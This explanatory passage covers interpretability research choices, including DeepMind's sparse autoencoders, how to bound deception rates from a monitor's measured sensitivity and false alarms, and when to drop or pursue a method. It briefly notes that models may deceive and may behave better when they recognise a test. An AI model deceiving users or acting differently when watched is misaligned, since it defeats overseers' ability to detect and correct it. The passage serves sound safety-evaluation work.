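Google DeepMind has not abandoned the tool. In December 2025 it released a much larger collection, covering every layer of its Gemma 3 models, but its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeated that fundamental research on such tools remained a low priority.

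The evidence suggests that the autoencoders tested so far are usually no better than a linear probe when researchers have labelled examples of what they are looking for. It is less informative about their ability to find things that nobody thought to label, which *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls their clearest advantage. DeepMind's decision was reasonable for a single team with other promising projects, but the same evidence would not justify the whole field giving up on autoencoders.

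### Detection limits in safety claims

"We found no sign of deception" is informative only if the reader knows how much deception the test would have found. Suppose a developer runs a monitor on $n$ independent conversations. It catches a share $s$ of deceptive ones, never flags honest ones, and flags nothing. The 95% upper bound on the rate of deception is then about

$$\frac{3}{ns}.$$

With 1,000 conversations, the bound is 0.4% if the sensitivity is 0.75 and 3% if it is 0.1. The bound can't be calculated if nobody has measured the sensitivity.

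Real monitors also raise false alarms. If this one flags 1% of honest conversations, an entirely honest model would produce about 10 flags. Seeing 10 would be reassuring, but the bound would more than double, to about 0.9%. Human review of the flagged conversations could lower the bound again.

Whether 0.4% is good enough depends on how the model is used. A model that holds a million conversations a day could still deceive users in 4,000 of them. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about four million conversations without a flag.

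The developer also has to measure the monitor's sensitivity on deception similar to the kind she fears. Usually she can only plant examples or train a model to deceive, and the resulting deception may be easier to catch than deception that arises by itself. A model that recognises the test may also behave better during it. To make a useful claim, she would therefore report that the monitor caught 75 of 100 planted lies of a specified kind, and that the rate of such lies on these prompts was below about 0.4%. Lan and colleagues argue that interpretability findings go unused in safety-critical settings because the people responsible cannot certify the findings as valid.

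In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends using a portfolio of methods to gain confidence that a system is safe. Two monitors that each miss 20% of deception would together miss 4% if their misses were independent. If both miss the same cases, they would still miss 20% together, so developers should test them on the same planted examples and report how many both miss.

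### Dropping a useful method or pursuing an empty one

Suppose a method would take 10 months to develop and would save 40 months if it succeeds. It is worth developing if its chance of success is above 10/40, or 25%. Suppose also that a researcher put that chance at 50% before running a test, and the result was not significant. If the test had 17% power, her estimate falls only to 47%, so she should continue. If it had 80% power, her estimate falls to 17%, so she should stop.

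Dropping a useful method is also a harder mistake to discover than pursuing an ineffective one. Researchers who pursue an ineffective method will probably notice eventually because they keep getting null results, but once they drop a useful method, they stop collecting the evidence that would show the mistake. This is a reason to keep a method easy to use after stopping resource-intensive work on it, as DeepMind did by releasing its autoencoders.

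Researchers who pursue methods that have no real effect can spend years refining a tool that a simple baseline would beat. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends setting time limits on open-ended exploration, checking its results on a measurable task, and designing new methods only after simple ones have failed.

It is often best to run a better test before deciding. If the method has a 47% chance of working, developing it immediately has an expected gain of 8.8 months. If the researcher first spends a month on a test with 80% power and continues only if the result is significant, the expected gain is 10.0 months, even though she would sometimes drop a method that works.
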